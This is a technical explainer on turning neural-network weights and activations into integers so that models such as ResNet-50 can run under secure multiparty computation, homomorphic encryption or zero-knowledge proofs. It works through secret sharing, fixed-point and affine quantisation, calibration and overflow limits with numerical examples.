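# Quantising neural networks for secure computation without significant loss of accuracy

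## Why secure computation needs integers

Quantising a neural network means replacing its real numbers with integers that represent them. These numbers are the weights, which are fixed after training, and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each new input. Phone makers quantise to save memory and battery, while cryptographers do it because practical protocols for secure computation work with integers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Such protocols could let a hospital get a diagnosis from someone else's model without showing the scan to the model's owner or learning the weights. Trained networks use floating point, a format in which every number has its own exponent, so their numbers must be converted to integers. A poor conversion makes the network misclassify images it used to get right. This loss of accuracy is measured against the floating-point baseline,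 which is the original pretrained model run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Three kinds of secure computation

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties evaluate a function together and learn its output without learning one another's inputs. In a common arrangement, the model owner and the client each split their secrets among two or three servers, which do the computation. *Secure Evaluation of Quantized Neural Networks* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2020) uses this arrangement for image classifiers. The secrets stay safe unless too many servers pool what they hold. Most systems assume that the servers are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. Protection against servers that cheat is available but requires more computation and communication. MPC protocols work by adding and multiplying integers modulo some number.

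Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine for the calculation. The client encrypts its input, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the result. With Paillier encryption, a building block of *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues, 2020), the server can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes allow that too, but each operation adds noise to the ciphertexts, so the server must occasionally refresh them in a slow step called bootstrapping. *Pacifo* (2026), a fully homomorphic system, takes 18.5 seconds to run ResNet-20, a small network, on the thumbnail images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and bootstrapping accounts for 43% of that time. The client and server send only one ciphertext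 each way, roughly 11.5 MB in total. *Jaguar* (2026), a hybrid, uses homomorphic encryption inside a two-party protocol. It runs the much larger ResNet-50 in 25.55 seconds on a local network, but the two parties exchange 962 MiB of messages.

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference address a different concern, that the provider of a remote model may have run a cheaper one instead. The provider proves to the customer that the output came from the promised model, without revealing the weights. The proof does not by itself hide the customer's input from the provider, who has to run the model on it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) explains that these proof systems represent a computation as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. Modern ones can also check that a pair of numbers appears in a fixed lookup table, but division is not a native operation.

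### Computing on shares

Most MPC for neural networks uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares that reveal it only when combined. In the additive version for two servers, the owner of a secret x draws a random number x₀ from 0 to 2^ℓ − 1, gives it to one server, and gives x₁ = x − x₀ modulo 2^ℓ to the other. In practice ℓ is usually 32 or 64. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with ℓ = 8, so that numbers wrap around at 256. To share the secret 5, the owner draws 201 for the first server. The second server gets 5 − 201 = −196, which wraps to 60. The shares add up to 261, which wraps to 5. Because 201 was drawn at random, 60 is equally random, and neither server can tell from its own share whether the secret is 5 or any other number.

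Suppose the servers now compute 3x + 2. The first computes 3 × 201 + 2 = 605, which wraps to 93, and the second computes 3 × 60 = 180. These are valid shares of the answer, since 93 + 180 = 273 wraps to 17, and the servers computed them without exchanging any messages. They can add two shared numbers or multiply a shared number by a public one in the same way, with each server working only on its own shares.

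Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. Written out, (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) contains the terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, and no server holds both factors of either. The usual remedy is a Beaver triple: random numbers a and b together with their product c, which the servers hold in shared form before the calculation starts and which neither of them knows. The servers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. Both differences look random, because a and b are. Then

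x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

and on the right-hand side every shared number meets only public ones. Take x = 5 and y = 7, with a = 20, b = 30 and c = 600. The servers reveal −15 and −23, and 600 − 450 − 460 + 345 comes to 35. Each multiplication uses up a fresh triple and one round of communication.

A round of communication takes much longer across a continent than between two machines in one building. Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026) measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle in *LRD-MPC*. Sending more data also adds time, with each megabyte taking 8 milliseconds on a link of one gigabit per second. Protocols reduce the number of rounds by sending all the messages for one layer of a network together, so that millions of multiplications share a single round. Even so, fifty layers in sequence, at 35 milliseconds each, add 1.75 seconds of delay, not counting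 any comparisons. Where the servers may know the weights, as in the drug-screening system of Pentyala and colleagues, multiplying by them needs no communication.

Comparisons take more work. To test whether a shared number is negative, the servers need its sign, which neither can work out from its own share. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so modulo 256 the number −5 becomes 251. The first server can hold 201 whether the secret is 5, in which case the second holds 60, or −5, in which case the second holds 50. The sign depends on a carry that travels up through the bits when the two shares are added, and the servers have to run a small circuit together to compute that carry on hidden bits. A simple adder handles one bit at a time and needs about ℓ rounds. Faster adders need fewer rounds but send more data.

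*Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) gives rough orders of magnitude for the work each operation takes. Compared with multiplying two shared integers, an addition takes about 0.1 times as much work, a comparison 10 times, and a division, exponential, logarithm or inverse square root about 100 times. Multiplications and additions can still take up much of the running time when there are many of them. In measurements by Tang and colleagues, the layers made of these operations took 42.8% of the running time of VGG, an image classifier.

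### Rings, fields and what both lack

A protocol's integers wrap around at a number called the modulus. With a modulus of 2^ℓ the integers form a ring, and with a prime modulus p they form a finite field, here called a prime field. Addition, subtraction and multiplication work the same way in both, but division does not. In a prime field, every number except 0 has an inverse, which is a number that multiplies with it to give 1. For example, the inverse of 2 modulo 7 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which wraps around to 1. But 2 has no inverse modulo 256, because every multiple of 2 is still even after wrapping around.

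Neural networks need fractions that approximate real values, and modular inverses do not provide them. Modulo 7, the inverse of 2 is 4, so half of 5 is 5 × 4 = 20, which wraps to 6. This is algebraically correct, because 6 + 6 = 12 wraps to 5, but 6 is useless as an approximation to 2.5. A weight of 0.37 therefore has no natural representation in a ring or a field, and someone must choose an integer to represent it.

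Neither structure has an order that addition preserves. If 1 were greater than 0, adding 1 to both sides repeatedly would make 2 greater than 1, 3 greater than 2, and so on up to the last number before the modulus. The next number after that is 0, which would then be greater than itself. Treating the upper half of the range as negative is only a convention, and it works only while results stay small enough. Modulo 256, for example, 100 + 100 gives 200, which represents −56 under this convention.

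The choice between a ring and a field depends partly on speed. Processors wrap around at 2^64 when a 64-bit addition overflows, so arithmetic in a ring modulo 2^64 needs no extra step, whereas a prime modulus needs an explicit reduction. Dalskov and colleagues ran image classifiers under both and found semi-honest protocols 4 to 10 times as efficient in the ring. One advantage of the field is that truncation, the division by a power of two after a multiplication, can use inverses.

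Checks against cheating are also simpler to build in a field. Liu and colleagues describe a common one, in which every shared value x has a tag α·x, where α is a key that no single server knows. A server that tampers with x has to change the tag to match, and in a field with Q elements it succeeds with probability 1/Q. In the ring modulo 2^k, the key might be 2^(k−1), in which case the tag can take only two values and a guess is right half the time. Designers have found ways around this, and Dalskov and colleagues benchmark ring protocols that withstand cheating.

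### ResNet-50 as a list of operations

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 that has become a standard test case for secure inference. It takes a colour photograph, usually 224 by 224 pixels, scores each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. In *CRYPTFLOW*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran it securely among three semi-honest servers in about 30 seconds per image, when most work on secure inference dealt with handwritten digits and thumbnails.

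Nearly all of ResNet-50's arithmetic consists of dot products. A dot product multiplies two lists of equal length entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. A convolution slides a small filter of weights over the image and, at every position, computes the dot product of the filter and the patch of values beneath it. ResNet-50's filters measure 7 × 7 in the first layer and 1 × 1 or 3 × 3 after that. The input to each layer is a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and each filter covers all of them. The shortest dot products have 64 terms, and the longest, with 3 × 3 filters over 512 channels, have 4,608.

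| Part of the network | Convolutions | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 112 × 112, 64 channels |
| Max pooling | 0 | 56 × 56, 64 channels |
| 3 blocks | 10 | 56 × 56, 256 channels |
| 4 blocks | 13 | 28 × 28, 512 channels |
| 6 blocks | 19 | 14 × 14, 1,024 channels |
| 3 blocks | 10 | 7 × 7, 2,048 channels |
| Average pooling | 0 | 2,048 numbers |
| Fully connected layer | 0 | 1,000 scores |

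Each of the sixteen blocks runs three convolutions in a row and then adds the block's input to the result. This residual addition gives the network its name. In four blocks the input has the wrong shape for the addition, so an extra convolution on the shortcut adjusts it. The network therefore has 53 convolutions, with 1 at the start, 48 in the blocks and 4 on shortcuts. The "50" in the name is the 49 convolutions outside the shortcuts plus the fully connected layer, which computes one dot product of 2,048 terms for each class.

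Batch normalisation follows every convolution. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result with two learned parameters. All four values are constants after training, so the computation never has to divide by a secret value. ReLU then keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The last ReLU in each block comes after the residual addition. Pooling shrinks the grids by taking the largest value in each window near the start of the network and the average of each whole channel near the end.

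Classifying one photograph takes roughly four billion multiplications, nearly all in dot products, and about nine million ReLUs. A protocol that adds with little overhead and multiplies with tolerable overhead suits the dot products well. The ReLUs, the max pooling and the search for the highest score all need comparisons.

### What floating point would cost

Floating point is still possible, since any computer program can in principle run under MPC or inside a proof. A 32-bit floating-point number holds a sign, an exponent and a 23-bit mantissa, which stores the significant bits. To multiply two of them, a processor multiplies the mantissas, adds the exponents, shifts the product back into standard form and rounds it. Addition takes more work, because the processor must compare the exponents, shift one mantissa until the two line up, add, find the leading 1, shift again and round. In a secure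 protocol the exponents are secret, so the protocol must compare hidden numbers and shift by distances that no server may learn. Addition takes almost no work on shared integers, but in floating point it becomes one of the most demanding operations.

Kumar and colleagues timed chains of two-party multiplications in floating point and in fixed point, where plain integers share one agreed scale.

| Multiplications in sequence | Fixed point (ms) | Floating point (ms) | Ratio |
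|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 72.35 | 28 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 278.8 | 57 |
| 100 | 21.65 | 2,735 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 199.6 | 25,281 | 127 |

The ratio rises with chain length because start-up time dominates the short chains. In the long chains, each further multiplication takes about 0.2 milliseconds in fixed point and 25 in floating point, so 127 is the better estimate of how much slower floating-point multiplication itself is. That figure does not carry over directly to ResNet-50, whose multiplications run in large parallel batches. The test also leaves out addition, where floating point should compare even worse. Kumar and colleagues treat floating point's inefficiency as a current limitation and note that their compiler could keep floating point if someone found an efficient protocol for it.

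The gap looks wider for proofs. Yoon and colleagues compared how long a provider would need to prove the seven matrix multiplications in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 48 such blocks, for a single token (a word or piece of a word). The proofs took 95 seconds with integers and would take an estimated 33.9 hours with floating-point numbers, nearly 1,300 times as long.

The floating-point figure is an extrapolation. Each matrix multiplication in this block has between 1,024 and 13,824 output columns, but Yoon and colleagues proved only eight columns of each in floating point and scaled the time up in proportion. For those eight columns, the gap was far smaller. Floating point took 19.0 seconds against 1.1 for integers on the shorter dot products, and 42.4 against 1.4 on the longer ones. Most of the final ratio therefore comes from the integer prover taking much less time per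 column on wide matrices than on narrow ones. The scaling probably also overstates the floating-point time somewhat. The longer dot products contain 2.7 times as many multiplications as the shorter ones but took only 2.2 times as long, which suggests a fixed overhead of around five seconds per proof. Removing this overhead from every group of eight columns lowers the estimate to about 26 hours, which is still impractical.

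A more serious reservation is that the two sets of timings come from different proof systems, so the ratio reflects the quality of the software as well as the number format. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in a much smaller test. They wrote one program twice for SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs, and changed only the number representation. The program computes a statistic from the probabilities that a language model gave to 4,096 tokens. The floating-point version needed 6.5 million processor cycles and 91 seconds of proving, while the fixed-point version needed 332,000 cycles and 33 seconds. SP1 adds about 25 seconds of overhead to any program, and without it floating point was roughly eight times as slow. The program mostly computes logarithms, which the fixed-point version looks up in a table, so it isn't representative of matrix multiplication. Still,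 the result suggests that a good part of the factor of 1,300 comes from differences between the provers rather than from floating point itself.

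## Representing real numbers as integers

Secure systems turn a network's real numbers into integers in two main ways. Fixed point uses one scale for the whole network, a real number that each stored integer is multiplied by to recover the value it represents. Affine quantisation, developed for phones, gives each array of weights or activations its own scale and usually stores each number in 8 bits.

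### Fixed point

A fixed-point encoding replaces a real number x with the integer nearest to x × 2^f. The exponent f is the number of fractional bits (bits after the binary point), and the scale is 2^(−f). With f = 12, neighbouring integers represent values 1/4,096 (about 0.00024) apart.

Multiplying a weight of 0.0371 and an activation of 1.83 by 4,096 (2^12) gives 151.96 and 7,495.68, which round to 152 and 7,496. The product of these integers, 1,139,392, includes the factor 4,096 twice, so it has 24 fractional bits. The truncation step, which requires its own protocol on secret shares, divides the product by 4,096 to restore 12 fractional bits. The result, 278.17, rounds to 278, which represents 278 / 4,096 = 0.06787. The exact product of the original numbers is 0.06789.

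Additions need no such correction, because both numbers have the same scale. In a dot product, the servers can therefore add the products and divide once at the end. Kumar and colleagues do this for every matrix multiplication, since each division discards bits. Most layers also add a bias, a learned constant for each output channel. *Slalom* (2018), a system in which a secure chip offloads the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted processor, encodes weights and inputs with 8 fractional bits but biases with 16, so a bias has the same scale as the undivided sum and can be added to it directly.

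Rounding to the nearest integer moves each number by at most half a step. If the weight w is off by d and the activation x by e, their product is off by w·e + x·d + d·e, so a weight's rounding error matters more when the activation is large. *Bionetta* (2025), a system for zero-knowledge proofs of inference, bounds the error of a product before truncation by 2^(−f) · 2·max(|w|, |x|) + 2^(−2f). For the weight and activation above, the bound is 0.0009 and the actual error is 0.00002.

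Kumar and colleagues round down instead. At 24 fractional bits, they store 0.1 as 1,677,721, rounded down from 1,677,721.6. Rounding down lowers every weight by half a step on average, and these errors add up, whereas errors from rounding to nearest mostly cancel. ResNet-50's longest dot product has 4,608 terms. With 12 fractional bits and every activation equal to 0.5, rounding the weights down lowers the result by about 0.28 on average, while rounding them to nearest typically leaves an error of about 0.002. Each further fractional bit halves both errors.

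The servers know f, which Kumar and colleagues keep public because dividing by a secret power of two takes much more work than dividing by a known one. They choose f by testing the converted model on validation data, so its value depends on the weights and reveals something about them. The leak is small, at most six bits, because there are 64 candidates.

### Negative numbers

In a ring, keeping negative numbers in the upper half of the range is two's complement, the format ordinary processors use for signed integers, in which −n becomes 2^ℓ − n. At f = 12, a weight of −0.0371 becomes −152, and with ℓ = 64 the model owner shares the number 18,446,744,073,709,551,464. Multiplying it by 7,496 and wrapping around gives 2^64 − 1,139,392, which correctly represents the product −1,139,392.

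This correspondence does not hold for division. Dividing 2^64 − 1,139,392 by 4,096 as an ordinary positive integer gives roughly 2^52, which represents about a trillion instead of −0.068. A truncation protocol must therefore account for the sign, even though no server has access to it.

A prime field of size p represents −n as p − n. *Bionetta* illustrates this with p = 9,967 and 5 fractional bits, which means multiplying each number by 32 and rounding. The number 0.2 becomes 6.4 and rounds to 6, while −0.3 becomes −9.6 and rounds to −10, which the field represents as 9,957. Their product is 59,742, which equals 9,907 modulo p and so represents −60. Multiplying two numbers with 5 fractional bits gives a result with 10, so −60 stands for −60/1,024, or about −0.0586, close to the exact answer of −0.06.

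*Bionetta* puts the boundary between positive and negative numbers at the largest power of two below p, rather than in the middle of the field, so that a single bit gives the sign. This makes the two ranges unequal. With p = 9,967, the boundary is 8,192, so positive numbers go up to 8,191 but negative ones only down to −1,775. The 254-bit primes used in real proof systems leave ample room for both.

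### Affine quantisation

The standard affine scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. An integer q stands for the real number

x ≈ m(q − z).

Here m is the scale, a positive real number, and z is the zero-point, the integer that stands for the real number 0. Each array of weights or activations has its own m and z. With 8 bits, q runs from 0 to 255, so for an array whose values lie between lo and hi, m is (hi − lo)/255 and z is −lo/m rounded to an integer. Rounding z shifts the range slightly, but it gives 0 an exact representation. This matters because convolutions pad the edges of an image with zeros and ReLU produces many more, so any error in representing 0 would be repeated in all those places.

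The scheme would be of little use if the servers had to convert back to real numbers before every multiplication. To see why they don't, let a₁, a₂, … be the integers for the weights, with scale m₁ and zero-point z₁. Let b₁, b₂, … be those for the activations, with m₂ and z₂, and let c be the integer for the output, with m₃ and z₃. The output is the sum of the products of weights and activations, so

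m₃(c − z₃) ≈ Σ m₁(aᵢ − z₁) · m₂(bᵢ − z₂).

The scales m₁ and m₂ are the same in every term and can move outside the sum. Dividing by m₃ and adding z₃ gives

c = z₃ + (m₁·m₂/m₃) · Σ (aᵢ − z₁)(bᵢ − z₂),

rounded to the nearest integer. Everything inside the sum is an integer, and the only real number left is the factor M = m₁·m₂/m₃. It doesn't depend on the input, so the model owner can compute it in advance.

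Jacob and colleagues found that M lies between 0 and 1 in practice. They write it as 2^(−n) · M₀, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1, and replace M₀ with the integer M′ nearest to 2^31 · M₀. To multiply by M, they multiply by the 32-bit integer M′ and divide by 2^(n+31). Because M′ is at least 2^30, rounding changes the multiplier by less than one part in two billion.

Here is a dot product with three terms. It includes the weight and activation used above.

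| | Scale | Zero-point | Range | Real values | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.004 | 128 | −0.512 to 0.508 | 0.0371, −0.22, 0.413 | 137, 73, 231 |
| Activations | 0.025 | 0 | 0 to 6.375 | 1.83, 0.64, 2.91 | 73, 26, 116 |
| Output | 0.03 | 100 | −3 to 4.65 | 1.1289 | 137 |

Subtracting the zero-point turns the weights into 9, −55 and 103 and leaves the activations unchanged. The sum is 657 − 1,430 + 11,948 = 11,175. The factor M is 0.004 × 0.025 / 0.03 = 1/300. Multiplying M by 2^8 gives 0.8533, so n = 8 and M′ = 1,832,519,380. Then 11,175 × M′ / 2^39 is about 37.25, which rounds to 37, and adding the output zero-point gives 137. This represents 0.03 × 37 = 1.11, while the exact result is 1.1289.

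Fixed point with f = 12 gives 1.1292 for the same dot product, with an error about eighty times smaller. But it uses larger integers, and its sum before truncation is 18,944,819, compared with 11,175.

Each bias is a 32-bit integer with scale m₁·m₂ and zero-point 0, so it can be added to the sum. In the example, a bias of 0.5 would become 5,000. Jacob and colleagues give biases this extra precision because each one is added to many outputs, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction. After adding z₃, the result may fall outside the range 0 to 255, so the protocol must clamp it. Dalskov and colleagues do this by comparing each output with both limits and selecting the right value without revealing which comparison succeeded.

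Fixed point is a special case of this scheme, as *QONNX* (2022) points out. If every zero-point is 0 and every scale is 2^(−f), then M is also 2^(−f), and the formula reduces to a sum of products followed by truncation.

### Rounding, clipping and calibration

A value inside the range of an affine encoding has a rounding error of at most m/2 in either direction. A value outside the range moves to the nearest end, and the distance it moves is its clipping error. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off between these errors. With a fixed number of bits, a wider range clips fewer values but increases m, the step between the values that neighbouring integers represent, and so allows larger rounding errors.

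*Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) expresses the trade-off as a formula. If x has probability density p(x), the expected squared error is

∫ R(x)² p(x) dx + ∫ (lo − x)² p(x) dx + ∫ (x − hi)² p(x) dx.

The first integral runs over the range from lo to hi, where R(x) is the rounding error. The other two cover the values below lo and above hi. When the steps are small, the rounding part is close to m²/12.

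Suppose nearly all activations lie between 0 and 6, but one in a million reaches 30. An 8-bit range from 0 to 30 has a step of 0.118 and a mean squared rounding error of 0.00115. Ending the range at 6 reduces the rounding error to 0.00005 but adds a clipping error of 24² / 1,000,000 = 0.00058, so the total falls by almost half. If one activation in ten thousand reaches 30, however, clipping at 6 raises the total to 0.058, fifty times the error of the wider range. The best range depends on both how large the large values are and how often they occur.

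Squared error does not capture everything that affects accuracy. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a method for choosing clipping ranges on analogue chips, assumes rounding errors average to zero but tracks the average clipping error separately. Clipping the top of a distribution only makes values smaller, so the errors can add up in one direction in a dot product over many clipped activations.

The model owner can read the range of the weights directly from the trained network. Activations depend on the input, so the owner runs sample inputs through the network and records the activation values. This step is called calibration. Post-training quantisation converts a trained model in this way, without further training. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network learns.

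Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, compared three ways of setting the range of activations. Maximum calibration covers the largest value in the sample. Percentile calibration clips a fixed share of the values, starting with the largest, so at 99.99% it clips one in ten thousand. Entropy calibration chooses the range that loses the least information, measured by how much the distribution of the values changes. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with 8-bit weights and activations. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is the model's first guess.

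| Calibration | ResNet-50 | Inception v4 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point baseline | 76.16% | 79.71% | 76.85% |
| Maximum | 75.82% | 0.12% | 22.3% |
| 99.9999% | 76.00% | 71.19% | 42.49% |
| 99.999% | 75.97% | 79.12% | 51.88% |
| 99.99% | 75.98% | 79.63% | 68.33% |
| 99.9% | 75.68% | 78.16% | 70.87% |
| Entropy | 76.05% | 79.60% | 72.06% |

The choice of quantisation method matters little for ResNet-50, where the best and worst methods differ by 0.37 percentage points, or 185 of the 50,000 test images. Some methods make Inception v4 unusable, presumably because a few very large activations widen the range the integers must cover. Clipping one value in ten thousand brings its accuracy back to within 0.1 points of the baseline. No method fully restores the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, and none is best for all three networks, so the model owner has to try several.

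These figures are somewhat better than a secure protocol would achieve, because a protocol that uses only integers has to round in more places. Wu and colleagues quantised the inputs of convolutions and matrix multiplications but left their outputs, and layers such as batch normalisation, in floating point.

Calibration does not always need real data. In *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, Bittner, De Cock and Dowsley (2020) used artificially generated inputs to calibrate a small network that recognises emotions in speech. Quantising the network to 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 72.11% to 70.32%. This is a difference of eight or nine out of about 475 test recordings, too few to tell whether calibrating with real recordings would have worked better. With exact truncation, the quantised model had the same 70.32% accuracy in a ring and in a prime field.

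The model owner calibrates in the clear before the protocol starts, which adds nothing to the protocol's running time but fixes the ranges before any client has sent an input. If a client's scan comes from an unfamiliar machine and produces unusually large activations, the protocol clips them, and nobody notices because all the values are secret. In fixed point without clamping, a value too large for the modulus wraps around, which does far more damage than clipping.

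### What finer scales cost

A per-tensor scale, which is a single scale for a whole array of weights, works badly when the ranges of the output channels differ widely. Jacob and colleagues report networks in which the range of one channel is more than a hundred times that of another. If the weights of one channel run from −0.5 to 0.5 and those of another from −0.005 to 0.005, an 8-bit per-tensor scale has a step of about 0.004, so the weights of the smaller channel round to only three integers. A per-channel scale gives each output channel its own step.

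Wu and colleagues compared per-channel and per-tensor scales by quantising only the weights, after merging batch normalisation into the convolutions. ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.14% with per-channel scales and 75.84% with per-tensor scales. For EfficientNet-B0, the accuracies were 76.72% and 12.93%, respectively.

A secure protocol can use per-channel scales with almost no extra work. It already multiplies every output by a factor M, which now differs from channel to channel. For ResNet-50, the model owner has to supply about 27,600 factors, one per output channel, instead of 54, one per layer. These factors add little to a network with roughly 25 million weights.

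Scales that vary along a dot product cannot be moved outside the sum. *QONNX* notes that this rules out per-channel scales for a layer's inputs, since the partial sums would need rescaling before being added. In ResNet-50, a single output can draw on 2,048 input channels. The same problem affects formats that give each group of 32 or 128 consecutive weights its own scale, which *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) includes in its tests of compressed models. With groups of 128, a dot product of 4,608 terms splits into 36 partial sums. If the scales are secret, each partial sum needs its own secure multiplication.

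The choice of zero-point has quite different consequences on a phone and in a protocol. Multiplying out the sum in the affine formula gives

Σ aᵢbᵢ − z₁ Σ bᵢ − z₂ Σ aᵢ + N·z₁·z₂,

where N is the number of terms. Engineers use this form on processors because a weight minus its zero-point may no longer fit into 8 bits. In the three-term example it gives 38,695 − 128 × 215 = 11,175, as before. The last two terms depend only on the model, but Σ bᵢ depends on the input and takes extra work each time. Wu and colleagues warn that this can cancel the speed advantage of small integers. They recommend symmetric quantisation for weights, in which the range is centred on 0 and the zero-point is 0, so that the term disappears.

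The warning matters much less with secret sharing, because subtracting shared numbers needs no communication and the shares are already far wider than 8 bits. Dalskov and colleagues subtract the zero-points before multiplying, so asymmetric weights need no extra secure multiplications.

ReLU removes all negative activations, so a symmetric range from −127 to 127 would leave half the integers unused. *Confounding Tradeoffs for Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives this as a reason to expect better accuracy from asymmetric ranges. Nagel and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to use unsigned integers from 0 to 255 with a zero-point of 0. This suits ResNet-50 well, since every convolution after the first receives only non-negative numbers. At 8 bits, the measured differences in accuracy between symmetric and asymmetric ranges are small. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks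 for efficient inference* (2018) found asymmetric ranges slightly more accurate, while Wu and colleagues found symmetric ones sufficient for every network they studied.

All the scales so far are static, meaning that calibration fixes them in advance. A dynamic scale fits the range to each new input, which avoids both clipping and wasted range, but it would require a lot of computation in a secure protocol. The first convolution of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers, and finding the largest takes 802,815 secure comparisons in about 20 successive stages, roughly as many comparisons as that layer's ReLUs need. The protocol would then have to divide by a secret number to obtain the new factor, which takes far more work than a multiplication. Revealing the largest value would avoid the secret division, but it would leak information about the client's image to the servers.

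### One wide scale or many narrow ones

Fixed point with a single scale is the simpler encoding to compute with, because every truncation divides by the same public number and numbers from different layers can be added without rescaling. However, it needs wider integers, because one value of f has to suit both the smallest weights and the largest activations. *SecONNds* (2025) runs SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, with 37-bit integers and 12 fractional bits, and Kumar and colleagues use 64-bit integers for ResNet-50.

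Affine quantisation adapts to each array, so 8 bits can be enough, but it needs a different factor M in every layer. Even to add two arrays, as in the residual connections of ResNet-50, the protocol must first bring them to a common scale. However, tools such as TensorFlow produce 8-bit models directly, so model owners can use standard software instead of a special converter. Dalskov and colleagues chose the scheme partly for this reason.

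The protocol still needs a wide modulus even though the integers are narrow. A dot product of 4,608 terms can reach 4,608 × 255², or about 300 million, and multiplying it by the 32-bit integer M′ takes the result to about 61 bits. Each 8-bit weight therefore takes up a full-width share, so the model does not shrink in the protocol as it does on a phone.

Keeping the scales secret requires further bits. The scales would reveal the range of values in each layer, so Dalskov and colleagues hide them, along with the number of places by which each result must shift. Hiding the shift requires an extra multiplication by a secret power of two. To make room for this multiplication, they use a 72-bit ring or a 128-bit prime field, so their 8-bit networks need a larger modulus than the fixed-point networks of Kumar and colleagues.

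A model owner who is willing to reveal the scales can avoid this last expansion. The owner can also restrict each layer's scale to a power of two, which removes the multiplication by M′ and leaves only a shift. Nagel and colleagues caution that this makes it harder to balance rounding against clipping, because the available scales are a factor of two apart. To avoid clipping, the owner may have to use steps almost twice as wide as necessary, which loses up to one bit of precision.

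## Choosing the precision and the size of the modulus

Before a fixed-point network can run under a protocol, its owner has to choose the number of fractional bits, f, and the width of the modulus in bits, ℓ. Small weights round to zero if f is too small, but if f is too large for ℓ, the integers become so large that sums wrap around the modulus and come out wrong.

### Too few bits and too many

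Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dot product of two terms, 400.1 × 0.3 + 200.1 × 0.1 = 140.04, which they compute in signed 64-bit integers, rounding every input down. At 2 fractional bits, the four inputs become 1,600, 1, 800 and 0. The factor 0.1 has disappeared, and the result represents 100. At 24 fractional bits the computation is

6,712,564,224 × 5,033,165 + 3,357,121,024 × 1,677,721

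The paper prints the two middle factors in the wrong order. Truncation turns this sum into 2,349,481,329, which represents 140.04000002. At 60 fractional bits, a signed 64-bit integer can only represent values from −8 to 8, so 400.1 doesn't fit and the result is meaningless.

The same calculation at other precisions shows where the trouble starts.

| Fractional bits | Sum before truncation | Result |
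|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 8 | 9,064,925 | 138.32 |
| 12 | 2.3 × 10^9 | 139.93 |
| 24 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 140.04 |
| 27 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 140.04 |
| 28 | 1.0 × 10^19 | −115.96 |

The largest signed 64-bit integer is about 9.2 × 10^18. At 28 fractional bits the sum exceeds this limit and wraps around, which lowers the result by exactly 256. The result gets worse gradually as the precision is reduced too far, but a single fractional bit too many is enough to cause an overflow that makes it useless.

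Kumar and colleagues find 24 bits the most accurate choice for this example, but that is partly luck. The inputs are 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are already slightly off, and rounding 0.1 down at 24 bits happens to cancel most of that error. At 27 bits all four are stored exactly, and the result is 140.0400075.

### How large a sum can get

Multiplying two numbers with f fractional bits gives a product with 2f fractional bits until truncation removes f of them, so the modulus must be large enough to hold the sum of the untruncated products. In a ring modulo 2^ℓ, with half the range reserved for negative numbers, the real value that the sum represents must stay below 2^(ℓ−1−2f).

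| Width of the ring | Limit at f = 12 | Limit at f = 15 | Limit at f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 128 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 37 bits | 4,096 | 64 | 0.06 |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^9 | 8.4 × 10^6 |

Each additional fractional bit divides the limit by four, and each additional bit of modulus doubles it, so adding a fractional bit without lowering the limit takes two more bits of modulus.

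If the weight integers have magnitude at most A and the activation integers have magnitude at most B, a dot product of N terms has magnitude at most N·A·B. ResNet-50's longest dot product has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 terms.

| Integers multiplied | Largest magnitude | Largest possible sum | Modulus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, minus the zero-point | 255 | 3.0 × 10^8 | 30 bits |
| Signed 10-bit | 512 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 32 bits |
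| Signed 16-bit | 32,768 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 44 bits |

A 31-bit prime field, the size that some newer proof systems use, covers values up to about 1.07 × 10^9 in either direction. It holds the 8-bit sum with a factor of 3.5 to spare. The 10-bit sum can wrap, but only if nearly all 4,608 terms are close to their extremes with matching signs, which is very unlikely. The field also has no room for the next step of affine quantisation, the multiplication by a 32-bit factor M′.

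Only the final sum has to fit within the signed range. For example, when the servers compute 100 + 100 − 90 modulo 256, the partial sum of 200 wraps to −56. Subtracting 90 gives −146, which wraps to the correct answer, 110. The servers can add the terms in any order.

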